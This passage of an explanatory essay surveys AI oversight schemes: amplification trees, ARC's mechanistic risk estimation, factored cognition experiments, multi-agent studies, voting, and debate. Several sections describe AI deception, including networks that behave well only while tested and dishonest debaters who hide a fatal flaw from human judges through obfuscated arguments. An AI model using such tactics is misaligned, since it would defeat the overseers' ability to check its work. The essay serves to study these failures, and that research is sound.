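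We can see the effect of size in a simple model. Each helper above the bottom level reads ten reports and passes on the most convincing one. One report in a hundred is wrong. The persuasiveness of right and wrong reports follows bell curves of the same width, but wrong reports are on average two standard deviations more persuasive, perhaps because they claim to be urgent.

| Levels of selection | Reports at the bottom | Chance that the report reaching the top is wrong |
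|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7% |
| 2 | 100 | 27% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 65% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | over 99% |

Nobody in the model is malicious, and the share of wrong reports at the bottom never changes. But a larger tree contains more wrong reports, and the helpers select for persuasiveness, which the wrong reports have more of. If wrong reports were only as persuasive as right ones, the chance of one reaching the top would stay at 1% for a tree of any size, and if they were less persuasive, the tree would filter them out. The result therefore depends on whether the readers tend to be persuaded by what is true, and a reader can be benign without having that tendency. Real helpers would also combine reports and check some of them, so the percentages show only the direction of the effect.

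Christiano thought the same two kinds of amplification could probably solve this problem by making the group as a whole more reliable and harder to attack. This looks partly circular, because security amplification already assumes that the group behaves well if its members do.

Wei Dai, who is also sceptical of such trees, replied that Wentworth relies too much on the record of human institutions. Economists attribute the failings of firms and markets largely to people wanting different things. Employees claim credit for other people's work, for instance, and sellers misstate their costs. If everyone had the same interests, Dai argued, most of the inefficiencies in economists' models would disappear, and it would be hard to explain why large hierarchical companies exist at all. The helpers in Christiano's tree are copies of one agent and have no competing careers.

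Wentworth answered that groups with a common goal still struggle to find out who knows what and whose work was useful. He had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. People also tend to play down evidence against their own answers without meaning to, and copies of a person would have the same habit. Another participant gave the example of a shared house where, during the pandemic, the housemates spent hours each week negotiating what everyone was allowed to do. They then agreed that each person would pay the house a dollar for every "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid, and the negotiations largely stopped. The housemates trusted each other to report their risks honestly, so the earlier difficulty had come from not knowing how much an activity burdened the others.

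Dai was not convinced that this carries over. Gathering such information is laborious, but the tree has in theory an unlimited supply of free labour, and he asked why that would not be enough. Others pointed out that copies of one AI could learn a careful procedure once and all follow it, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth doubted that size would help, since the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Separately, he claimed that most problems can't be split well.

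Dai's reply is a strong answer to failures caused by rivalry, but it doesn't address persuasive messages, which can mislead helpers even when their interests don't conflict. More labour could make matters worse, as in the model above, unless the helpers spend it on checking. Wentworth agreed that he would be much more optimistic if helpers could run experiments, because an experiment can refute a message that everyone finds convincing. Both sides argued mainly from economics and working life. A direct test would be to plant false but persuasive messages at the bottom of a tree of honest helpers and count how many levels up the helpers pass them.

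### Pieces that cannot conspire

Christiano now leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to make AI safe by estimating how often a neural network would do something catastrophic, then training the network until the estimate is acceptably low. ARC would split the calculation of this estimate into parts, and no helper has to be trusted with any of them. But there is still the question of whether good parts make a good whole.

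In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Michael Winer, speaking for himself, calls checking a neural network one neuron at a time an extremely bad approach. Deception depends on how the neurons, the network's simple units, interact, so a network can deceive people even though no single neuron can. Winer says each piece must be benign on its own and also unable to coordinate with the others towards a bad outcome.

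To meet it, he would require the pieces to be both simple and independent. A neuron is simple, but it isn't independent, because its behaviour is correlated with that of other neurons. The helpers in an amplification tree aren't independent either. They exchange messages, and because they are copies of one another, the same argument can mislead all of them.

Winer illustrates independence with arithmetic. Give each whole number the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so that 6 = 2 × 3 gets +1 and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 gets −1. We want the average value over all numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. After checking m of them, we could estimate the average in two ways:

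```
sampling:       (sum of the m checked values) / m
independence:   (sum of the m checked values) / 2³⁰
```

If we check a hundred numbers and every value is +1, sampling gives an average of 1. The second method gives about 0.0000001, because it assumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that one number's value doesn't help predict another's. The hundred results therefore don't change its estimate for the numbers we haven't checked.

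In this example, sampling at random usually works well, and the second method can do badly if its assumptions are wrong. The second method is more useful when an AI may be behaving well only because it is being tested. An AI that behaves well in a hundred tests and badly afterwards would mislead anyone who assumed the tests were representative. Under the second method, good test results don't count as evidence about untested cases unless somebody supplies a reason, drawn from the network's structure, to expect the same behavior. ARC calls such methods *mechanistic*, though it has no exact definition of the word.

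Independence can also make very rare disasters measurable. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe occurs only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is

```
10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸
```

Someone who tested the AI on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ tests to see all three conditions occur together, but only about three million to estimate their probabilities separately. However, the combined estimate depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, as they would if three parts of an AI coordinated, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

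The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore needs a way to find out which parts of a network are connected. It expects that wherever independence fails there is a reason, and that an algorithm given this reason as an explanation could correct its estimate. The explanation might be as long as the network itself and no easier for a person to read. ARC plans to build it up during training, as the connections form, because cryptographers have grounds to think that the workings of a finished network could be impossible to discover by any practical inspection. ARC hopes that finding the explanation will take no longer than training, which would roughly double the total time.

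Its standard for success is the *matching sampling principle*. The principle is that for every type of network, some mechanistic method, given a suitable explanation, does at least as well as random testing in about the same time. Random testing with N tests has an average squared error equal to the variance of the results divided by N.

The main published result is about untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic type of network, with randomly chosen connection strengths. They wanted to estimate the average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve. Their method describes the neurons' values in each layer by their averages, how they vary together, and further quantities that measure departures from a bell curve. It calculates this description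 layer by layer until it reaches the output, without running any input through the network.

For a network with n neurons in each layer and a target squared error of ε², the computing time grows as follows:

```
random testing:   n² / ε²
new method:       n / ε²
```

Wu and colleagues proved this for networks with a fixed number of layers and neurons that compute polynomials, when the target error is small enough. They also tried the method on networks with a more common kind of neuron, arranged in four hidden layers of 256. It beat random testing across a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer, which is encouraging for a method meant to predict catastrophes.

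Random networks are a favourable case because their neurons are nearly independent. The typical covariance between two neurons, a measure of how far they vary together, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the width of the layers. Training can create strong connections, which are what an overseer would worry about. *Competing with sampling* reports substantial progress, but no full solution, for a network with two layers of connections where only the second is trained. The method for random networks isn't expected to work even there, because the quantities it leaves out may be the largest. The problem was also unsolved for random networks that reuse the same connections at every step.

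Winer concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into an explanation, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also done little work on realistic inputs, such as questions to a chatbot, or on deciding which behaviour the estimate should reward. That decision matters for the principal because a network could have a very low estimated risk of catastrophe and still not do what the principal meant.

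Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training, which he thinks is less likely than not. *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025) lists a series of posts in which David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, examines three obstacles, the first of which is finding explanations.

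Christiano puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. According to the summary of an interview by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he also thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control an AI far more capable than themselves. If ARC's plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that the researchers will find out within six to twelve months.

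## Which tasks can be split at all

Amplification depends on being able to divide a problem among helpers, as well as on the helpers being trustworthy. *Factored Cognition*, a primer by the non-profit research group Ought, defines *factored cognition* as breaking demanding learning and reasoning tasks into many small, mostly independent ones. The *factored cognition hypothesis* is that any task can be split this way until each piece is small enough for somebody to do in a few minutes, without knowing what the whole task is about.

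### Explaining a statement by simpler ones

Rafael Harth, who has worked on the theory of factored cognition, made the hypothesis more exact. In his version, an *explanation* of a statement s consists of other statements, plus the claim that together they imply s:

```
explanation of s:   s₁, …, sₙ,  and  "s₁, …, sₙ together imply s"
```

Suppose s is "there are infinitely many prime numbers". It has this explanation:

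- Take any finite list of primes, multiply them all together and add 1. No prime on the list divides the result.
- Every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor.
- These two facts together imply that there are infinitely many primes.

Harth treats the last line as a statement like any other, so a doubter can ask for an explanation of it too. (The result has a prime factor, which can't be on the list, so no finite list contains every prime.) If a statement is false, every explanation of it contains at least one false statement, because true statements can't imply a false one. An explanation therefore can't lead a judge to a false conclusion if the judge never accepts a false statement.

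Let d(s) be how hard a particular person finds it to verify s, on a scale where 1 is the most that person can manage. We can then build up the set of statements that the person can come to verify through explanations:

```
D₀    =  all statements with d(s) ≤ 1
Dₖ₊₁  =  Dₖ, plus every statement with an explanation that lies entirely in Dₖ
D     =  all statements that belong to some Dₖ
```

A question can be split in principle if its correct answer is in D. Harth proved that an idealised form of debate works exactly when this condition holds. One AI gives an answer and an explanation, and an opponent picks a statement to challenge. The first AI explains that statement and the opponent picks again, until the first AI stops and a person tries to verify the one statement that remains. Harth assumes both AIs are as capable as possible, so the first AI always finds the easiest explanation.

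The helpers in an amplification tree have a harder task than a debating AI, because they have to find the answer as well as explain it. Harth compares the debating AI to a professor choosing the clearest way to present a known result, and the tree to a student still working it out. Suppose a statement has a million possible explanations, only one of which a person can verify. The statement is in D, but a helper who can try a hundred explanations at random has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the right one. Similarly, the student may never think of multiplying the primes together, even though anyone can follow the argument once they see it.

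Harth leaned towards thinking that a tree of people would not become superintelligent. People split problems better as they learn more and form new concepts, which is hard to reproduce with helpers who each work briefly and then leave. A reviewer of his work replied that an AI might be trained to approximate an enormous tree. If every helper asks two others, a hundred levels contain about 10³⁰ helpers, and a tree of that size could find good splits largely by trial and error. This would work only if training can reproduce the behaviour of a tree too large to run, and if the helpers can recognise a good split.

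Andreas Stuhlmüller made a similar distinction in a 2018 talk, also published as Ought's *Factored Cognition*. A tree of people who answer short questions can run any computer program, so if the tree fails on a problem, it is because nobody in it can come up with the right program. He thought an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook would be particularly hard, because a reader who has worked through the earlier chapters has spent weeks building up concepts, while a helper has 15 minutes. He also considered having helpers interpret a sentence in a language none of them knows, and expected that finding the right split would be substantially harder than understanding the sentence.

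### Experiments with people

Between September and November 2018, Ought had 103 volunteer programmers work in relay on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. One puzzle asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes with the problem, the code and a shared page of notes, and then a new player took over. Working alone, a player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. They averaged 72 minutes per puzzle, which is within that 20-to-90-minute range.

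The longest chain had 41 players. They made good progress, but a mistake in one line of code remained at the end because the program had become too complicated for anyone to search in ten minutes. One player later recalled doing best when somebody had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. On other puzzles, the same player opened ten pages of notes and spent the whole turn reading.

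The players were inexperienced, and Ought did not rigorously compare them with people who worked alone. A relay is also only a loose test of the hypothesis, because each player received the whole problem and continued from where the last one had stopped. In a tree, each helper would get a self-contained question.

By October 2019, Ought (2019) had moved from splitting tasks to splitting the evaluation of an expert's work, with more than 60 participants. The person who makes the split is then in the professor's position, because the expert already knows the answer.

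The main published results come from Ought (2020), which used film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive view of relations between men and women. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert argued for it with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to be valid. Ought accepted a claim only if the judges considered every step likely to be valid.

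| What the judges saw, one step at a time | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, so the arguments helped. But Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates separately for each row, after seeing the data. Under two other settings, accuracy in the last row was 59% and 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Wei Dai commented on the forum post announcing the results, Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no later update.

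In one case, the judges accepted a false claim that the critic was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the critic emphasised the film's politics, described its politically charged reception and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. But it was the film's artistic treatment of history that had excited the critic. In Harth's terms, the false statement was that the subclaims implied the conclusion. The second expert could object only by quoting the review, but a quotation can't show that something is missing from the review.

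Other claims failed because their evidence was spread over the whole text. A review may spend two paragraphs on scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and their effect is hard to convey in a few short quotations. Quotations can also mislead, as with a film about activists whom the critic called "kids" and "brats". Judges who saw only those words could easily believe that the activists were still at school, whereas a reader of the full review would have learned that one had finished college. Ought expected larger arguments to help with such cases, but did not test this.

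### Summaries of summaries

Long books seem easier to split, because they already come in parts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then to summarise groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each summary without reading the book, because they only had to compare it with the text it summarised.

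The researchers had people read 40 popular books from 2020, too recent to be in GPT-3's training data, and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. About 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, roughly the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% scored 5. Many of the model's summaries read more like a list of events than a coherent account.

Combining the chapter summaries may be part of the problem. A remark in the second chapter may seem trivial until the last chapter shows that it gave away the murderer. The worker who summarises the second chapter has no reason to include it, and no later step can recover it. Today's models can take in a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to split the task to summarise one, but an overseer who hasn't read the novel might still want it split.

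### How much has to split

Wentworth accepts that some problems split well. His examples are production lines and competitive markets in interchangeable products. A factory that needs screws can buy them from any supplier without knowing how the supplier makes them.

He argues that a plan to align AI by splitting needs much more than this. It has to split the alignment problem into subproblems repeatedly, and a single subproblem that people can't split without losing something crucial can ruin the result. If each of 300 subproblems independently has a 99% chance of splitting well, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This estimate is too pessimistic if some of the subproblems that don't split well are small enough for one person to solve whole, but people would be using the method because much of the work is too large for that.

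Wentworth cites ordinary companies as evidence that people often split problems badly, and expects anyone who has worked at a technology firm with more than a dozen employees to agree. One critic replied that groups clearly achieve things that individuals can't. The critic said that among start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, a company's final value rises roughly in line with its number of employees, and almost all those worth more than $100 million have over 100 people.

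Wentworth answered that success leads to hiring more than hiring leads to success. Instagram, as he remembered it, had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. A hundred people also put in a hundred times as many hours as one person, so we should expect them to get more done. Factored cognition depends on whether they still succeed when none of them does a large part of the work. Large firms are a biased sample too, because a firm whose work can't be divided has little reason to hire a hundred people.

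Another participant estimated from a handful of mostly programming projects that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so that 100 people do the work of ten. If that is right, splitting a task among 100 people wastes nine-tenths of their labour. That would be expensive for a company, but it might be acceptable if the workers were a tree of cheap AI copies.

Adding workers to a task doesn't help if nobody knows what to ask them. A sceptic of factored cognition compared it to a meeting in which each person presents a report and leaves. In a real meeting, somebody who has been silent for an hour may hear a suggestion and remember trying it last week without success. To ask for this information in advance, a coordinator would have had to know that the suggestion would come up and who had tried it.

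Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. The film reviews suggest one reason. In a formal proof, everything relevant to a step is written down, so a computer program can check that the step follows. But nobody had quoted the part of the review that mattered in the argument about the Chinese ban.

### One agent or several

Experiments on AI agents now provide better-controlled evidence than anecdotes about companies. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four multi-agent designs. In the first, the agents work separately and a program joins their results. In the second, a coordinator directs them. In the third, they talk to each other, and the fourth combines a coordinator with conversation. All had the same tools and roughly the same total number of steps.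 The table gives the change in success rate relative to the single agent, averaged over models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

| Task | Worst multi-agent design | Best multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Searching the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

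In financial analysis, different agents could research different sources at the same time, and a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A coordinator had one agent look up the recipe, a second check the supplies, which all the agents could already see, and a third craft the wall. This example shows a bad split more than a task that can't be split, though a three-step task hardly needs splitting.

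Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Their statistical model picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, but explained just over a third of the variation in performance. The AI models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the software results come from 20 tasks per configuration.

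Many other comparisons are unfair to the single agent, because several agents make more calls to the model. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies to correct for this. When a single model could also answer several times and take the most common answer, or had a matching budget, multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate. Multi-agent systems had beaten a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared once the model could answer repeatedly. *PACE* covers a deliberately chosen set of studies, six of them sceptical. By contrast, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports gains of 1.3 and 2.7 points for two multi-agent methods on a broad set of exam questions, using comparable compute. Most of these systems have agents discuss the same question, so the results provide little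 evidence about dividing a question into parts.

One of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments divided the evidence among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, which had to choose the right one of four candidates. All five saw the same four clues, which favoured a wrong candidate. Six additional clues favoured the right one, and each copy saw two of them. After discussing the choice, the copies were right 18% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A single copy that saw all the clues was right 93% of the time and used about a thirtieth as much text. The task could in principle be split, since pooling the clues would have solved it, but all five copies mentioned every additional clue they had in only 6% of cases.

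Whether splitting a task helps can depend on the model. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct. Dividing the proof into subgoals worked much better than working on it undivided for Google's Gemini 3, but worse for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

Newer experiments show that teams of agents can still help with hard problems, as long as the teams aren't too large. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), the best of ten teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 agents working alone on 10 of 12 tasks. The gains were largest where a single agent rarely succeeded. On one mathematics formalisation task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0. But a single team of 100 did 8% to 30% worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where it was tested. On two of those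 tasks, it also did worse than the best lone agent.

Sometimes the only clear gain from splitting a task is speed. In *RoboTeam* (2026), agents running GPT-6.1 Sol control groups of robot arms. A single agent and three multi-agent systems each completed between 27 and 29 tasks. Dividing the work typically sped it up by a factor of between 2.3 and 2.6, and the gain grew with the number of arms.

In October 2026, Anthropic advised that business customers often do better with a single agent, which fits this pattern. Its engineers found that companies often gave each department its own subagent, copying the organisation chart rather than the structure of the task. One customer had a dozen specialist subagents, which made the service slower and its tone inconsistent. The model often no longer needed much of this extra structure. Anthropic makes exceptions for parallel jobs, overfull contexts,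 and cases where one agent struggles with conflicting instructions or a choice of tools. This is a vendor's account of its own customers, not a controlled experiment, and what holds for agents that serve shoppers or office staff may not hold for other work.

### Splitting for the overseer

In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It may well have split the problems in its own reasoning, but in most cases nobody had to plan a split for it. Wentworth thought splitting had its best chance in mathematics. If a model can solve research problems there without a prepared split, the case for splitting as a way to make AI more capable is weaker than in 2018. Splitting is still useful for some parallel work and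 some very hard tasks, but its main justification is now oversight.

Ought gave supervision as one reason for factored cognition. People can supervise an AI by its results alone or by the steps it takes to reach them, but they can only supervise steps they understand. In a modest example from the *WybeCoder* experiments, dividing the task into subgoals made the agents' progress easy to follow, even with models that performed worse when the task was divided.

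An overseer also needs less from a split than a solver does. The AI can solve the task whole and the split can come afterwards, as an explanation by someone who already knows the answer, like Harth's professor. For a mathematical result, that explanation can be a formal proof. Ought's experts also knew the answer when they argued for their true claims, because they had read the whole review. Under the rule by which the judges accepted only one false claim, they still rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

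## How errors accumulate and hide across subtasks

Ought required every step to convince the judges, and this rule excluded many true claims. Long chains of subtasks have a similar weakness, because when a result depends on every subtask, each additional one is another chance to fail.

### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole task succeeds is

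```
pⁿ
```

A worker who gets 99% of steps right has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. To have the same chance over 1,000 steps, the worker would need to get 99.9% right, which means making errors about a tenth as often. Christiano warns that errors may compound in the same way from one round of amplification to the next.

Real tasks can go better or worse than the formula predicts. A long summary with one wrong detail may still be useful, and a later worker may notice an earlier mistake. But a mistake can also mislead the next worker and cause more errors.

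An obvious remedy is to have several workers do each step and take the majority answer. With three workers and two possible answers, a step succeeds if at least two of them are right, which has the probability

```
p³ + 3p²(1 − p)
```

If three workers attempt each step independently and each is right 99% of the time, their majority vote is right 99.97% of the time. Voting on every step therefore raises the chance of getting 100 steps right from 37% to 97%. But voting helps only if the workers are right more than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

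The calculation also assumes that the workers make mistakes independently. Suppose that one step in 200 misleads all of them in the same way, and that the rest of each worker's 1% error rate is independent. Three workers then complete 100 steps about 60% of the time, and adding more workers can't raise this above 61%. Aksu (2026), in *Maestro Order*, found the same ceiling in a simulation, which confirms the arithmetic but isn't evidence about real AI models. Aksu advises using different models, prompts or tools, because voting works poorly when the workers are nearly identical. Amplification is exposed to this problem because it relies on copies of a single assistant.

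### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to get a small language model through a very long task. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate fell to zero.

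Each agent in the experiment made a single move. It received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returned the next move and the new position. A program passed the new position to the next agent. For every move, the program collected answers until one of them had k more votes than any other. If all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

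```
1 / ( 1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ )
```

Suppose an agent gets one move in a thousand wrong and k, the required lead, is 3 votes. The vote then picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, and the chance of completing the puzzle is 99.9%. Without voting, that chance would be less than 10⁻⁴⁵⁵. A puzzle with a thousand times as many moves would require a lead of only one more vote for the same reliability.

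Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, with k = 3, and it made every move correctly. The tiny steps were essential. If each agent had returned 1,000 moves at once, each vote would have been for a whole sequence. An agent that is right 99% of the time on single moves would produce a correct sequence about once in 23,000 attempts, so the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

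Shared errors mattered even in such a uniform task. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, two separate runs never went wrong on the same move, but this is only weak evidence that their errors were independent. Each run contained only about ten errors, or one in a thousand moves, so the two runs would often have none in common even if each error had a one-in-ten chance of recurring in the other run. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain, especially when the program accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers removed some of these cases, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

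Meyerson and colleagues defined what counts as a step and supplied the strategy in advance, so the agents did not have to work out how to split the task. They wanted to test whether agents can carry out a plan, not whether they can think of one. They acknowledge that a short program also solves the puzzle. Finding good steps automatically is a separate problem.

Voting can't repair a mistake in the instructions, because all the voters share them. The strategy in the experiment works for any even number of disks. A common strategy of this kind alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move with another disk. With 21 disks, this builds the tower on the second peg instead of the third, even if every agent follows the strategy perfectly and every vote is unanimous.

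Meyerson and colleagues suggest that splitting a task into tiny steps could also make AI safer, because an agent that sees only one step has little opportunity to cause harm or conspire with others. But this narrow view also makes it harder for the agent to notice that the whole task is going wrong.

### Sound votes, rejected conclusion

Overseers often have to combine judgements on which reasonable people differ, whereas a move in the Towers of Hanoi is either right or wrong. Suppose the hospital asks three doctors whether to transfer a patient to the partner hospital. They agree that the transfer is acceptable only if the patient is fit to travel and the partner can do the operation.

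| | Is the patient fit to travel? | Can the partner hospital operate? | Should the transfer go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor B | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

If a coordinator splits the question in two, takes a majority vote on each part and combines the results, it will approve a transfer that two of the three doctors reject. This happens even though each doctor's answers are consistent and nobody has miscounted. Legal scholars call this the *doctrinal paradox* because they first described it in courts where several judges decide a case together.

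More subquestions can make the conflict worse. Suppose ten doctors consider ten conditions that must all hold, and each doctor thinks a different one fails. A majority of nine to one then accepts every condition, so the coordinator approves the transfer even though all ten doctors oppose it.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no voting rule meeting a few modest requirements always gives a group a complete and consistent set of judgements. Their proof covers two or more people judging two separate statements and the claim that both are true. It requires that the rule works whenever each person's opinions are consistent, counts everyone equally, and decides every statement in the same way, looking only at what people think of that statement.

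The doctors can avoid this problem by voting only on the two conditions and letting the decision follow, or by voting only on the decision. Suppose each doctor is right about each condition 80% of the time, independently. The table gives the chance that the group approves the transfer under each method.

| What is true | Vote on the two conditions | Vote on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 80% | 70% |
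| Only one condition holds | 9% | 7% |
| Neither condition holds | 1% | 0.5% |

Voting on the conditions leads to more approvals, both right and wrong, than voting on the decision itself. An overseer who fears a wrongful approval much more than a wrongful refusal therefore has a reason to put the decision to a vote. Holding both votes takes little extra effort, and a conflict between them suggests that somebody should look again. But overseers can cast both votes only if they see the whole question. In Ought's experiment with film reviews, each judge saw a single step, so nobody could object to the conclusion.

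### Flaws that nobody can find

The doctors were all trying to give the right answer, but someone who wants a false conclusion accepted can split the task in a way that hides the flaw. This is a danger in debate, where one AI defends an answer and another challenges it, claim by claim, until a person can judge the claim that remains. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 and proved that it can work, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find a flaw if there was one.

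*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics questions, judged by people who knew less physics than the debaters. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that the opponent had no practical way to locate. In such an *obfuscated argument*, many steps support a false conclusion and at least one is wrong, but neither debater knows which.

One of their examples involves RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so it must have smaller factors, but nobody is known to have found them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so the debater splits the range up to the square root into two parts and claims that neither contains a factor. The debater then splits each part again, always so that the factor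 is equally likely to be on either side. After 20 rounds there are

```
2²⁰ = 1,048,576 claims of the form "no factor lies between a and b"
```

RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, only one of which is below the number's square root, so exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this but can't identify the false claim without finding the factor. A judge who checked 1,000 of the claims at random would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

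Recursive checking does no better, because in each round the honest debater has to guess which half of the claims contains the false one. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is one in 1,048,576. If any guess is wrong, the debate ends up at a true claim, and the judge, who doesn't have time to check all the claims, sides with the dishonest debater.

The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because an honest argument may be just as long. Suppose an honest debater presents a valid proof with a million steps, and the opponent replies that one of them must be wrong but can't say which. A dishonest argument of that length can look the same when the judge checks a few steps, because almost all of its steps are right too. A judge who trusts arguments that pass such checks will accept some false conclusions, and one who rejects them all will also reject true ones.

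Barnes and Christiano don't think a judge would be fooled by the example with the number. The honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors, so a mistake in the argument about the test would be easier to spot. They had more trouble telling honest and dishonest arguments apart in physics. Honest arguments there could also need dozens of steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater.

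They also give a general recipe from logic for defending any false statement F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts both A and A ⇒ F. Here X ⇒ Y means "if X, then Y", which is false only when X is true and Y is false. The debater then supports each of these two claims in the same way, with two further claims built on another uncertain statement, B or C.

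| What is actually the case | The only false claim among the four |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false and B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true and C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true and C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Each of the four claims has a one in four chance of being the false one, and someone who doesn't know whether A, B and C are true can't tell which it is. Each repetition of the trick doubles the number of claims. The debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, so the argument is easy to produce.

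Amplification has a similar problem, even when no helper is dishonest. A split may include subquestions that the assistant can't answer reliably. Barnes explained in the discussion of the report that a tree of helpers that reached a wrong answer through such a split can look the same as one that reached the right answer through a good split, unless somebody examines the whole tree.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can trust two kinds of argument: those small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, and those robust enough to remain correct unless they have many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

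### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the opponent an easier job. Alice, the *prover*, makes the argument. Bob, the *estimator*, doesn't have to find the flaw in it and only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
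2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how they depend on one another.
4. A program works out what these new estimates imply for the claim that Alice split, and compares this with Bob's earlier estimate.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with that subclaim.
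6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and this verdict takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Alice's average reward in each round is

```
weight × direction × (probability that the new estimates imply − Bob's earlier estimate)
```

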